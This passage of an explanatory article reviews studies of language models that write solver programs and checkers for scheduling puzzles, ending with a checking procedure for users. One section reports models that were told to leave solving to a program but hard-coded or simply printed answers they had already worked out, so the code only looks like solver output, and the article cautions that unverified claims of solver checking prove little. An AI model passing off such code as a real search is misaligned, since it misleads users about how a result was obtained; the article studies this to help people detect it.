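| Full travel plans | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Routes through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The loop allows up to ten attempts, compared with one without it, so part of each gain comes from the extra attempts. The largest gain, GPT-4o's on city routes, may also have little to do with planning. Without the loop, GPT-4o scored 3.4%, below the smaller GPT-4o mini's 6.2%. This suggests that something like the format of its replies lowered its score, and the loop corrects formatting too.

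A checker can accept a correct schedule only if the model proposes one, and on the hardest tasks the models often proposed few. For routes through ten cities, GPT-4o went from no correct plans out of 200 to 6 with a checker, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 to 15.

In further tests with GPT-4o mini on the calendar tasks, detailed feedback worked better than just saying that the proposed time didn't work, but naming only the first fault worked about as well as listing all of them. Asking for several candidates in each round raised the success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%. For the travel-planning tasks, Gundawar and colleagues removed options from the prompt once the checker had ruled them out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. GPT-4o then solved 36.1% of the tasks instead of 21.1%. Solvers similarly drop values that can no longer work.

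### What each arrangement guarantees

| Result | Solver with constraints from the model | Model with an outside checker |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule | It meets every rule in the program | It passes every test in the checker |
| "No schedule exists" | Proved, for the rules in the program | The checker can't establish this |
| No answer in time | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
| A rule is missing | The schedule may break it | The schedule may break it |
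| A rule is too strict | The solver may wrongly find the puzzle impossible | The checker may reject every good schedule |

With a correct checker, the loop never outputs an invalid schedule, which Gundawar and colleagues present as its main advantage. But this guarantee depends entirely on the checker, and their study includes two examples of inadequate checks. The original benchmark for the calendar tasks compared each answer with a single stored solution, although some puzzles had several, so Gundawar and colleagues had to rewrite the test to accept the others. In the task about friends, the goal is to schedule as many meetings as possible, but the checker they describe tests only whether each planned meeting can take place, so it would accept a plan to meet just one friend even when more meetings were possible.

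### When the model also writes the checker

Most rotas have no ready-made checker, so the user will probably ask the chatbot to write one. This can work on simple tasks. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write checkers for their tasks, and these needed only small repairs, such as corrected function calls, to match the existing checkers.

But a model that misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake in both programs. If the solver program applies the pair rule only to neighbours, and the checker uses the same loop, the checker will accept the schedule even when it breaks the user's rule.

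*FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 large planning problems from published research, gives some evidence of how often solver programs and checkers need repair. Its developers used Claude Code to write a solver program and a checker for each problem. They ran each checker on the solver's answers and fixed the mistakes this exposed in both programs until the two agreed. Fifteen researchers then compared everything with the original papers and still found solver programs with missing constraints and checkers that were incomplete or tested nothing. On average, each problem went through two to three rounds of repair.

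The developers don't say how many of these faults a solver program and its checker shared. But agreement between the two was not enough, because a checker that tests nothing accepts every solver's answer.

A checker is more useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the solver program. Suppose one program in ten gets a rule wrong, and half of those errors come from ambiguous wording that would mislead the checker in the same way. Then 5% of the programs contain an error that the checker will miss however many times it runs. A different model might catch it, and so might a person who knows the rule's intended meaning.

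### Translation compared with direct solving

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues tested whether translating a puzzle into a program beats solving it directly. They gave six models 100 puzzles from each of four sets: calendars, city routes, meetings with friends, and logic-grid puzzles. In one condition, the model wrote the answer itself. In the others, it wrote a program, either in ordinary Python or for the Z3 solver. If the program crashed or found no answer, the model could revise it up to five times.

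Four of the six models were reasoning models, and translation did worse than direct solving in 12 of their 16 pairings with puzzle sets. For the two models without long reasoning, it did worse in 4 of 8. Translation also became less reliable as puzzles grew. In 10 of 12 pairings, the Python programs' success rate on the fifth of puzzles with the most constraints was less than half their rate on the fifth with the fewest.

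To find out why, the researchers read 80 examples by hand. The programs rarely crashed after revision. For Qwen3, 95% of the semantic errors were constraints that the program stated wrongly. One program treated a start time as an end time, and another had 9:16 where the puzzle required 9:18. A solver can't detect these mistakes because the wrong constraints are still valid ones, so it returns a schedule for a slightly different puzzle.

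With only 100 puzzles in each set, a small difference in one pairing could be due to chance. On three of the four sets, the models were fairly good at direct solving, so a solver could help less than it would with a month's rota for 50 nurses. But allowing retries only for the programs favored translation.

Sharma and Sharma ran a small test of the same kind on harder scheduling puzzles, which they describe as limited and exploratory. Nine models wrote programs for 470 of the puzzles. GPT-5.4 improved from 8.5% with direct solving to 39.6% with code, GPT-5.4 mini from 10.2% to 27.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 8.9% to 20.6%. The other six got worse. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the nine at direct solving, fell from 34.7% to 14.6%, and Llama 3.3 fell from 10.2% to 0.6%.

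The nine models averaged 16.5% when solving directly and 17.4% with code. The average barely changed because large gains and large losses nearly cancelled out. The published average for direct solving on these puzzles, 21.5%, covers 13 models, including GPT-5.5, which was not tested with code.

| Family | Direct solving, average of the nine | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Job-shop | 8.7% | 46.0% |
| Project, single-mode | 1.6% | 5.7% |
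| Project, multi-mode | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Nurse roster, 28 days | 63.0% | 23.9% |
| Nurse roster, 7 days | 20.3% | 3.1% |
| University timetable | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A job-shop puzzle has hundreds of constraints but very few kinds, so a program with two or three correct loops handles all of them. Sharma and Sharma's generator uses three categories of statement for job-shops, but 15 for seven-day nurse rosters and 21 for 28-day ones. Each category is another chance to misread a rule or to turn a preference into a requirement. This would explain why GPT-5.4 solved all 100 job-shop puzzles with code but none of the 80 seven-day rosters.

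This explanation is incomplete, because single-mode projects also have few kinds of rule, yet GPT-5.4 solved only 13% of them with code. The model may have made mistakes while copying hundreds of names, durations and dependencies from the text into the program. Sharma and Sharma don't break down the failures, so some programs may instead have crashed or run out of time.

GPT-5.4's gains from code also don't contradict the earlier comparison. GPT-5.4 wrote its direct answers without any working, so code replaced a very weak method, whereas the reasoning models in the 2025 study could already search at length in prose.

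### Programs for very large problems

The problems in *FrontierOR* are much bigger than any a chatbot user is likely to bring; a typical one has about 40,000 variables. They cover delivery routes and facility locations as well as schedules. The model gets only a description in ordinary language and has to write a complete program, which may call the solver Gurobi. If the program crashes, the model can revise it up to five times. The program has to pass a test on a tiny example before it runs on large ones, for up to an hour each.

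| Model | Programs that ran | Valid answers on large examples | Valid, within 1% of Gurobi's result and at least as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 69% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 58% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 34% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 9% | 4% |

The gap between the first two columns matters most to an ordinary user, because a program that runs without an error message can still return an invalid schedule or none at all. Wrongly stated constraints were among the most common faults, along with answers in the wrong format. For Claude Opus 4.6, they made up 39.1% of the errors.

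Misreading was not the only obstacle at this size, since the programs still had to find a valid answer within the hour. When five strong models also received the exact mathematical formulation for 50 of the problems, their average share of valid answers went from 49% to 46%, so knowing the right constraints didn't help on the whole.

Feedback from a checker helped much more. For the 50 hardest problems, *FrontierOR* started with programs that gave valid answers in 65% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol then revised these programs in three automated systems. It could try up to 20 candidates per problem and received reports of broken constraints and scores on one example. On examples not used for feedback, the share of valid answers rose to between 89% and 96%. As with LLM-Modulo, some of this gain comes from having more attempts. The checkers were also unusually good because the researchers had already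 corrected them.

### Programs that contain a ready-made answer

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues noticed that some models solved the puzzle in their reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed the answer. Several of the same researchers studied this more closely in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). They collected 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b at calendar, meeting, logic-grid and Blocksworld puzzles. The researchers had told the models to write a program and leave the solving to it.

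In 85% of the attempts, the model tried values for the unknowns anyway, and in most of these it reached a complete answer before it wrote the program. This work took up 24% of all the reasoning tokens and was usually wasted, because most of the programs then searched for the answer again.

However, in 163 of the programs that ran (9%), at least part of the answer came from the model's own working. Of these, 47 printed a finished answer without computing it, 88 hard-coded some decisions, and 28 searched in an order chosen to reach the answer the model already had. Most of the 47 came from gpt-oss-120b on the meeting puzzles.

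A program that only prints an answer the chatbot has already worked out lacks a solver's guarantee, even if it looks like solver code. When the chatbot's working had the wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that simply printed it was right, while programs that ran their own search found the right answer in 32% of such cases. When the working had the right answer, all 26 printed answers passed the test, so a valid schedule doesn't show that the program searched for it. A ward manager would discover that it hadn't only after changing a nurse's leave dates and getting the same rota.

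Warnings in the prompt reduced this kind of solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the details worked far better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and travel distances with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The model couldn't print an answer for values it had never seen. On the calendar and meeting puzzles, this removed 97% of the solving in the model's working. Accuracy did not fall, and may have risen slightly.

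The researchers used another language model to label the working because the 2,000 attempts were too long to read. On a sample of 110 paragraphs, its labels matched a person's 94% of the time.

### Does a chatbot use code without being asked?

None of these studies shows how often current chatbots decide for themselves to run code on a scheduling puzzle. Sharma and Sharma forbade code in their main test, and models in the translation studies were asked to write it. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often reason in text where code would work better. The code a chatbot can run may also depend on the product. When Schwartz wrote his account, ChatGPT could run Python but not load OR-Tools.

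It's therefore safer to ask explicitly for code, and to ask for the program and its output along with the schedule. If the user can't see what ran, a statement such as "I verified this with a solver" is no more reliable than any other report of success.

### A procedure for a user

1. **List the rules.** Number them, and mark which ones are hard constraints and which are preferences. Include the obvious ones, such as "everyone is in exactly one group each day", because a solver won't assume them. For any rule with two possible readings, add a small example of what it forbids.

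2. **Ask for code.** Ask for a program that uses a solver, with a labelled block for each numbered rule, and compare the blocks with the list. The program should read names, dates and other details from a separate table, and it should distinguish "no schedule exists" from "ran out of time". If it reports that no schedule exists, look for a rule that is too strict before giving up.

3. **Run an independent check.** Open a new conversation, preferably with a different model, and ask for a checker based only on the numbered list. Don't paste in the solver program, since the new model might copy its mistakes. Run the checker on the finished schedule. For a small schedule, a tally by hand works just as well.

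4. **Test a schedule that is deliberately broken.** Take the finished schedule, swap two people from different groups on one day, and run the checker again. In the nine-person puzzle, any such swap in a valid schedule produces exactly eight faulty pairs, and the checker should name them all. If it reports nothing, it isn't testing that rule, and its approval of the original schedule was worthless. One broken schedule tests only the rules that it breaks, so a hospital rota needs several: one with a nurse on shift during leave, one with too few people at night, and so on down the list.
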